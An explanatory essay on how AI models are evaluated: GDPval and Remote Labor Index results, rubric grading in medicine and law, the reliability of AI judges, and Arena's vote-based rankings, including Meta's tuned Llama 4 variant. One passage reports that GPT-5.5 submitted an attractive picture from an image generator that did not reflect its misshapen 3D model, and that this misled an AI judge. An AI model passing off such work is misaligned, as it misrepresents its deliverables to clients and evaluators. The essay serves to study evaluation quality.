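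Checking and redoing the work takes up most of the time that a model saves. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, who needed 404 minutes on average, but an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a deliverable for the first time. If a professional lets GPT-5 try once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough, they finish only 1.12 times faster than by working alone. With GPT-4o, they finish slower than by working alone. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always notices when the work isn't good enough.

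### Newer results and a version with AI judges

Models soon passed the professionals on this test. The 2026 *GDPval* poster gives the top model roughly 74% wins and ties, and Brand and Burnham identify it as GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The poster compares these scores with a "parity line" at 50%, which is too low when ties count as successes. With 14% ties, a model as good as the professionals would win 43% and lose 43%, for a score of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro is still well ahead, since it lost only 26% of its comparisons. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties, and parity with that many ties is about 60%.

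These results are from around the end of 2025. The company Artificial Analysis has continued to test newer models on the 220 public tasks, but with AI judges and without the human deliverables. The judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the results determine each model's Elo rating. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version, and GPT-5.2 led with 1428. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the current version uses a panel of AI judges and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points.

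In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 highest at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The three are effectively tied, because each rating has a margin of error of at least 25 points and a model with a ten-point lead wins only about 51% of comparisons. Ratings from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 1861 on version 2, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, but has 1730 on version 2.1.

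The comparisons include no human deliverables, so the ratings cannot show whether any of these models does better work than a professional. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it still lay ahead, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. Artificial Analysis once included GDPval-AA in its main index of model intelligence but now reports it separately.

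In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied many more tasks, collecting over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 job tasks. They found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so their results do not cover work such as video or architectural drawings.

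### Would a client accept the work?

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety designed a test around freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of finished work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and narrowed 550 projects to 240. These include 3D product models, floor plans, animated advertisements and music. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost the client $633, while the median was 11.5 hours and $200.

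The evaluators decide whether the AI's work satisfies the client's brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three people judge each project, and the majority verdict counts. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

The evaluators see the freelancer's work labelled as the reference, so this comparison is not blind and they could be harsher on the AI. But bias cannot explain scores this low. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Bias could matter more as the AI's work improves and more of the comparisons are close.

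Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% in GDPval, but nearly every project failed, so their evaluators would often have agreed by chance. If 94.4% is the average agreement between two evaluators, they disagreed on 5.6% of deliverables. On average, just under 2% of each of the six agents' projects passed. For both figures to hold, a single evaluator must have passed about 3% to 5% of deliverables. Agreement beyond chance is then only about 0.15 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is probably no better than GDPval's.

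The evaluators agreed much more about the many obvious failures than about the few possible successes. By the same calculation, when one evaluator passed a deliverable, a second would have passed it less than 40% of the time. The researchers sensibly audited every deliverable that the evaluators had marked as successful. They also expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, which is enough to notice that a video lasts only eight seconds but may not be enough to find a subtle error in a building plan.

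### Why one test gave 74% and the other 4%

In February 2026, the best model won or tied on 74% of GDPval tasks, while the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and passed 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects, so the gap is not only due to comparing different models.

Judging work by whether a client would accept it does not explain the gap either. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losses on GDPval, they rated about 71% usable or better. If all its wins were usable too, about four fifths of its deliverables would have been usable. The Remote Labor Index is stricter, because the work must also meet the brief as well as the freelancer's does, but a win or tie on GDPval requires something similar.

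The kind of work matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require research and writing, and usually produce text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index left out projects that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web viewer, which Brand and Burnham think biased it towards visual and audio work. AI's few early successes on the index included reports, logos, sound effects and code for interactive charts, most of which need only text, code or a single image or sound. Mazeika and colleagues see the two results as compatible, because GDPval shows that AI could help people with common tasks, while their own index measures whether it can take over a whole project.

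The evidence is mixed on whether longer projects are the explanation. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, newer models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026). Current models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

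The test conditions also caused some of the early failures. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Later agents had more time and better tools, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the poor conditions explain only a small part of the gap.

### Faster progress and a faked picture

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, where it is still first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%). Scale AI gives no confidence intervals, but Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects, which gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%, well above the 2025 score of 2.5%.

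Better test conditions account for some of the increase. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticises the work until it accepts the result or the money runs out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, three quarters of the median price clients paid the freelancers. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables and says none would be acceptable as finished work. Fable 5's 3D model of an engagement ring looks convincing at first, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude.

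Newer models have also fallen short on an employer's own tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work from its office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge for its projects. The center adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. But the same judge was far too lenient on two newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Human evaluators had rejected at least 28 of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation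 of 0.90.

One project shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes, which current AI judges cannot do reliably.

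## Grading against written criteria in medicine, law and other fields

A rubric, or written list of criteria, can require a grader to check specific things, such as opening a bathroom's 3D model as well as its picture. Researchers in medicine and law now do much of their testing with rubrics.

### One medical answer, seven small questions

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her father, who is 70, takes the blood thinner warfarin and hit his head in a fall two hours ago. He has a mild headache, and she wants to know whether he can take ibuprofen. The danger is bleeding inside the skull, which warfarin makes more likely and ibuprofen can make worse. A doctor could write the following rubric for the reply.

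| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends him to an emergency department now | +10 | no | yes |
| Advises against ibuprofen | +6 | yes | yes |
| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | +4 | yes | no |
| Suggests taking a list of his medicines along | +3 | no | no |
| Uses plain language | +2 | yes | yes |
| Says it is safe to watch him at home | −9 | yes | no |
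| Recommends aspirin instead | −5 | no | no |
| Total | | 3 | 18 |

An answer's score is usually its total points divided by the sum of the positive points, here 25. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who describe their software for this kind of grading in *Autorubric*, also raise any negative score to zero. Answer A scores 12% and Answer B 72%. Without the two negative criteria, Answer A would score 48% even though its advice could kill the patient.

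The grader now answers seven small questions instead of one large one, but these can be hard too. If a third answer says the father should "see a doctor today", one grader may judge that this meets the first criterion and another may not. Their scores then differ by 40 percentage points.

### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI released the best-known medical test of this kind, HealthBench, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to the AI summaries in Google's search results. About 30% of the criteria it used described something to avoid.

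OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes/no verdicts by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were "yes", two physicians answering "yes" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The physicians' agreement beyond chance was therefore modest, at about 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

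GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. This measure averages the F1 scores for criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it doesn't, so a grader who marked every criterion as met would score only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and found a macro F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians and 0.681 for the physicians' agreement with each other.

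These verdicts cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Nearly all of the 48,562 criteria apply to only one conversation each, and the comparison did not test them. These narrower criteria may be easier to mark because they tend to be more concrete.

Unusually strict or lenient physicians explain little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the individual case. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was vague or incomplete, but on only 13.4% where medicine has no settled answer, about the same as where nothing was uncertain (13.2%). If the daughter had not mentioned warfarin, for example, physicians could reasonably differ over whether a good answer must send her father to hospital.

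Clearer questions would therefore help, but this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which cannot be checked because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Jackson and colleagues, who found that pathologists re-reading a borderline type of breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

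*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, compares a newer grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, with physicians, but measures them against different labels. GPT-6.1 Sol reached a balanced F1 of 0.795 against a final set of labels, while the physicians' figure of 0.756 measures their agreement with each other. Against the final labels, the two physicians reached 0.858 and 0.898. Those scores favour the physicians because the labels came from settling their own disagreements, so a fair figure for a physician probably lies between 0.756 and these scores. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored the average case 22 percentage points too low. The best of the nine graders tested was a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, at about 0.85.

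In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own requests about consultations, documentation and research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples come from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

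OpenAI built this test and ran its own product on it. The format may also put doctors at a disadvantage, because a doctor writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows and can lose points for each omission. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the official score is adjusted for length. This adjustment corrects for long answers in general, not for particular omissions.

Concrete criteria make an AI judge agree more closely with experts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, compared a judge that followed general principles with one that checked relevant items from a list of more than 100 yes/no clinical criteria. Chance-corrected agreement with six experts, who had not helped write the criteria, rose from 0.43 with the principles to 0.79 with the criteria. With the criteria, agreement was perfect for answers about a user's health data but only 0.66 for explanations.

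### The same rubric in different hands

Many clinical studies use rubrics that also score the quality of reasoning. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They asked eight AI models to score the same answers with the same rubrics.

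The table shows how often three leading commercial models agreed with the physicians' score, and how often two physicians agreed with each other. PrecepTron is a judge that the researchers trained. Two scores agree if they differ by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5 for diagnoses in hospital and emergency cases, or by at most 10% of full marks for the other tasks.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Two physicians |
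|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published hospital cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% | 67% |
| Treatment and management decisions | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% | 77% |
| Diagnosis, emergency department | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

No model matched the physicians on all five tasks. The best commercial model matched them on three and fell short on the other two. The widest gap was on the 19-point rubric, which gives marks for proposing possible diseases, citing evidence for and against each, naming the final diagnosis and suggesting next steps.

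Strictness explains much of that gap. The physicians gave these answers 74% of full marks on average and so did Gemini, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A judge that always marks 15 points lower than the physicians falls outside a 10-point margin every time, even if it ranks the answers in the same order. Correcting for this would take a separate adjustment for each task, because Claude, for example, was 17 points harsher than the physicians on the published hospital cases but 4 points more lenient on the emergency cases.

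The percentages can also make a judge look better than it is. Physicians gave the hospital cases an average of 4.4 out of 5, so a judge that always gave 4 would count as agreeing with every score from 3 to 5. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini and the physicians have nearly the same percentage, but weighted kappa is 0.80 for Gemini and 0.92 for two physicians. The percentages for physicians and AI judges are also not always directly comparable, because the physicians' figure compares individual scores, while the AI judges' figures use joint or averaged scores where these exist.

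### Training a small judge on a few cases

PrecepTron is based on Qwen3-32B, an open model that can run on a single graphics card inside a hospital, so patient records don't have to leave the building. Buckley and colleagues trained it on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Most of those scores were high, so the researchers repeated the examples with low and middling scores to stop the model from learning to give high marks. Without this step, agreement on consultation notes barely changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

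Training raised agreement with the physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored answers to only two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%, although the test covered just four other cases. Putting five scored examples in the model's instructions was less dependable and lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. The pattern was similar for the chemistry exams that Rao and Callison-Burch studied. Five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human graders from 78.0% to 80.7%, while a much smaller model trained on graded answers had reached 86.8%.

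PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading, so it can show how a new model would have done in an old study. Because it learned to mark as the original physicians did, it can't confirm that their marks were right, and Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits their biases.

### High marks for the first forty words

The researchers gave GPT-5 only the first few words of a case, asked for an answer, and then repeated this with longer and longer extracts. PrecepTron scored every answer cheaply, which made the experiment practical in a way it would not have been with human graders.

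The hospital cases were too recent for GPT-5 to have memorised, and a typical one is about 1,080 words long. After reading roughly the first 40 words, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten possibilities for 42% of the cases. When it could name only three, the figure was 14%, so most of the apparent success came from the length of the list.

Some of the guesses were reasonable. GPT-5 put anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis first when given the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this". This brain inflammation often affects young women and was part of the correct diagnosis. A doctor might think of it too, but would keep investigating.

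The 19-point rubric gave more worrying results. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of full marks on all four test cases after reading no more than about 40 words of each, yet in three of them the patient's disease was not among the three it listed. One opening mentioned only a 63-year-old woman with worsening fatigue. GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency from hidden bleeding, and depression. Its orderly reasoning earned more than 15 of the 19 points, but the patient had pernicious anaemia, which comes from a lack of vitamin B12.

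GPT-5 also reached 80% on four of five management questions, three of them within the first ten tokens (words or parts of words). The questions themselves revealed important details. One asked whether to draw fluid from the abdomen and chest of a woman with cirrhosis, and standard advice on cirrhosis was enough for a high mark.

PrecepTron may have graded too leniently. It was trained on answers to complete cases, and no physician marked the answers to partial cases. For a patient with a racing heart, it gave full marks to a list of diagnoses that omitted the actual cause, an abnormal passage between the gullet and the sac around the heart. But lenient grading cannot be the whole explanation, because some of GPT-5's early diagnoses were plainly correct.

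Rubric writers can test a rubric by scoring two answers to the same case, one based on only its first line and the other on the whole case. If the first scores almost as well as the second, the rubric rewards general knowledge more than the use of evidence. Buckley and colleagues suggest revealing cases in stages and giving credit for revising a diagnosis when new information calls for it.

### Legal answers with more than one defensible result

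In law, two opposite conclusions can both deserve a good mark. Nagl explains that German examiners are not allowed to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, or to penalise the same mistake twice. This is hard to build into a rubric. Suppose question A carries four points and question B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate with good reasons to answer no never reaches B. If the total stays at ten, this candidate can get at most four points, but if B is left out of the total, a much shorter answer can earn full marks. Nagl wants the examiner to set a rule for such cases in advance, and found no study that had tested an AI grader on them.

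AI judges usually predict human marks more accurately when they have guidance written for the particular exam. In the work that Nagl reviews, models that marked German criminal law papers without a sample solution or rubric produced scores almost unrelated to human scores. Giving GPT-5 both a sample solution and a marking scheme raised its weighted kappa with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public law. The marking scheme helped more than the solution did. However, the study had only 87 scripts, and the same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with human graders.

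Human graders also need written criteria. On a German public law exam graded on an 18-point scale, a marking scheme cut the spread between graders from 5.25 to 2.94 points.

An exam answer can still earn points on most criteria but fail as a whole. Karp and colleagues, whose study is also in Nagl's review, had an AI judge mark three model-written judgments from a Polish exam for members of the public procurement appeals board. Given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, the AI judge awarded them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends specifying in advance, in the rubric, which errors are serious enough to fail an answer, but nobody has tested whether this would have changed the AI judge's marks.

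### One missing citation in the Thai bar exam

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) is the Thai study in which most AI judges agreed with the majority of examiners where the grading rules had a gap. The researchers gave a mock Thai bar exam to 42 students and practitioners and eight AI models, without telling the examiners that models were taking part. Three examiners and 26 AI judges then marked the same 15 answers, using the official grading regulation and a reference answer.

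On 12 of the answers, the examiners agreed with one another about as well as the three AI judges that the researchers studied most closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 compared with 0.79. The large disagreements were over three answers to a question about a company director's authority, which reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that justified it. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns at most one point out of ten if the reasoning is unusable and seven or eight if it is good, but there is no rule for when a decisive citation is missing. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them 6 to 8.

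The 22 AI judges on the majority's side gave these answers an average of at least 5 points. Three others fell between the two readings, and GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner with an average of 2.3. The three closely studied judges all named the missing section in their explanations. The examiners had seen the omission too, and the disagreement was about how many points to deduct for it.

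Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing an AI judge makes this worse. If developers pick the judge that agrees most closely with a panel, they will reject any judge that grades as the panel's minority does. A candidate needs roughly half marks to pass, so the choice of reading could decide who qualifies as a lawyer.

The evidence that AI judges generally side with the majority is thin, since it comes from three answers to one question, where only one examiner disagreed with the majority. The three closely studied judges also gave these answers an average of 5.9, a point below the majority's 6.9, so they may have been compromising between the two sides. A larger study could use several gaps in the rules, including some where the majority is strict. If the AI judges were still lenient in those cases, leniency would explain the result better than deference to the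 majority.

### Does a shared standard create real agreement?

Two 2026 studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about what graders need. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, on 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams. The models then marked all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges only 0.2%. More expensive models gave almost the same marks.

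Lin then removed parts of the guidance for 12 of the questions. When the judges had the official answers but not the detailed criteria, the intraclass correlation between them was 0.89, almost the same as the 0.88 with full guidance. When Lin also removed the official answers, the correlation fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics problem, which they could solve themselves, but they did much worse on questions where they needed the official answer.

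No human marked any of these answers. To check the marking, Lin submitted the official answers as if candidates had written them, and they received 99% of full marks. This is weak evidence that the marking is accurate, because a judge that has the official answer only needs to match the submission to it.

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judge 100 writing tasks with no official answer, such as stories and business plans. When each judge wrote its own rubric, their scores for two models' work correlated at only about 0.24. When the judges shared five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria, the correlation rose to about 0.62. Song and colleagues conclude that shared structure accounts for 62% of the agreement, a figure they get by dividing the rise in correlation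 by the higher correlation.

The figures don't fully support their claim that much of this agreement is an illusion. Two excellent judges can disagree if one scores a story's suspense and the other its historical accuracy. Giving them the same headings makes them score the same thing, so their agreement should increase somewhat.

One of their examples is stronger evidence of a shared mistake. The task was to write an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China after the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. Gemini gave one pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, praising its professional presentation. When the judges had to write down relevant knowledge about the field before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed less because two of them had noticed a serious problem.

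Song and colleagues also report that this step raised agreement on educational and academic writing and slightly lowered it on literature. These results call for caution because overall agreement fell by about 0.18 at the same setting, yet it fell by no more than 0.06 in any field they describe. They also had no human scores to check which judgements were right.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. An official answer gives a judge information it may not have, while a heading such as "style" only tells it what to score. Lin's six questions without published criteria, mostly essays, resemble the writing tasks. The correlation between judges on those six was only 0.47, and they gave nearly every answer the same mark. Reasoning effort also began to matter when the official answers were missing, as Song and colleagues' tutoring example suggests it would.

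Neither study tests what happens when the shared standard is wrong. A researcher could insert some false official answers and see whether judges follow them or notice the errors.

The claim that grading needs no intelligence does not hold for all rubrics. In Buckley and colleagues' data, three leading models graded the same answers with the same 19-point rubric, and their average marks differed by up to 17 percentage points. On the German law exams, the marking scheme helped GPT-5 more than the solution did, whereas Lin found the opposite. An official answer is probably enough when a question has a few definite points to find. For a long argument, graders also need to know how much each step is worth.

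### The criteria that graders dispute most

Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark reports from three AI research agents against 931 yes/no criteria. The two judges agreed 78.5% of the time, or 0.53 after correcting for chance. It is easier to check whether a report names three competing theories than whether it criticises them well, and the judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that asked for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those that asked for a list of items or for depth.

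These disputes can affect which system appears to win. Google's research agent beat OpenAI's by seven points when Claude was the judge, a difference too large to be explained by chance. When Gemini was the judge, the lead was only four points, which could easily have been due to chance.

In Borgohain and Mariathas' analysis, physicians disagreed most often about whether an answer should have asked for more information (30.0% of cases) and least often about whether it expressed the right amount of uncertainty (19.2%). They disagreed more on criteria that called for a value judgement than on factual ones, but the wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the variation.

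Splitting a vague quality into yes/no questions usually makes graders agree more, though partly because it discards information. Two graders who would score an argument 3 and 5 out of 5 can agree that it "discusses the counterargument", but their answers don't record how well it does so.

### What the rubric leaves out

A rubric can only penalise mistakes that its criteria cover. Suppose Answer B also says that the father may take eight grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual maximum for adults. None of the seven criteria mentions paracetamol, so the answer still gets 72%.

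*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this weakness by inserting false statements into medical answers and scoring the original and altered versions. On HealthBench, the two versions tied less often when a question had more criteria. Adding criteria at first made the scores better at separating original answers from altered ones, but the improvement then levelled off.

The doctor could add a criterion that deducts ten points for any dangerous falsehood. But to apply it, the grader would have to check every statement in the answer, which requires medical knowledge that the rubric was meant to make less necessary.

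Criteria can also miss how the parts of an answer work together. Nagl describes JudgmentBench, in which practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored them with rubrics. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs, at 0.38 compared with 0.20. The rubrics may have been poor, since nobody had validated them against graded answers. The researchers had also produced the three levels by prompting a model, so that every quality improved together, which makes it unusually easy to pick the better answer. In a real comparison, lawyers may have to choose between a memo that finds more of the legal issues and one that argues a single issue better, and they would have to decide which matters more.

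## Votes and ratings from ordinary users

Comparing two answers takes less preparation than grading one against a rubric, so untrained people can do it. The best-known public ranking of language models relies on their comparisons. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. Its users choose the questions and judge the answers.

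### From a vote to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any request and sees answers from two models side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, that B is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site discards conversations in which someone tried to make a model identify itself, limits how often a popular prompt counts, and removes voters whose choices look arbitrary.

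Simply counting wins would favour a model that had met weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, instead use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each model a score. If a and b are the scores of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes. It gives less weight to votes on pairs the site shows often, so the choice of pairs does not distort the result.

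Under this formula, odds multiply. If voters prefer A to B by 3 to 2, and B to C by 3 to 2, then they should prefer A to C by 9 to 4, or 69% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. As with any pairwise comparison, the ranking does not show whether any of the models is good.

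Arena publishes the scores on the same scale as Artificial Analysis' Elo ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)).

ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text in mid-November 2026, with 1526 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 24th, with 1485. With a 41-point lead, Gemini would win about 56% of decisive votes between the two. Gemini's margin of error was 10 points, and its range overlapped with those of the next two models. Arena now publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst place that the margins of error allow, which for Gemini would be first to third.

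### Why ask the public?

Users write new questions every day, and there is no answer key to leak. Chiang and colleagues found 600 topic groups among the early requests, and the largest held only about 1% of the requests. By August 2026 the text ranking drew on more than 7.9 million votes for 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). Voters also know what they wanted from the answer, which an outside grader has to guess.

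The people who vote may not be typical users of AI. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. The group is probably broader now, since LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users. But people may ask different questions when they are trying out a model than when they need an answer.

Arena has also started to record what users do, and since June 2026 its ranking of agents has used signals such as whether they download a file or ask for another attempt. A download suggests the work looked useful, though the user may not have checked it yet.

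### Long answers and bold type

In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested whether style was the reason. They added a term for length to the formula:

The probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − gz)), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

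The program estimates g, the effect of length, from the same votes it uses to estimate the scores. Dividing by the total length makes a difference of 20 words matter more between short answers than between long ones. Similar terms cover headings, bold type and lists.

Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers three times as long, so z is 0.5. If g were also 0.5, the wordier model would win 56% of the votes. Without the adjustment, it would lead by about 43 points, slightly more than the gap between first and 24th place in November 2026.

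With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers, so replacing the voters with a model would not remove the problem.

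The adjustment for style can overcorrect. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and their method cannot fully separate the two effects. It also accounts only for measured features, which don't include flattery or a confident tone. The adjustment later became the default for ordinary chat, but Arena dropped it from its search ranking in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently.

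Other voting biases became apparent in 2026, when Arena began turning some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases in the same way as it does for answer length.

### A model tuned for the site

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because the model did not seem better to them than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entered version was customised to suit human preferences. They then added the released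 version, which did significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and the researchers found no private variants from academic labs. A company could publish only its best variant's score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

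Picking the best of several scores raises the expected result even if all the variants are equally good. If their scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of σ, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5σ above it, and the best of 27 about 2σ. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

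Arena replied that the first difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from such luck. Arena had a stronger case against the paper's simulations, which put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures imply a spread (σ) of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

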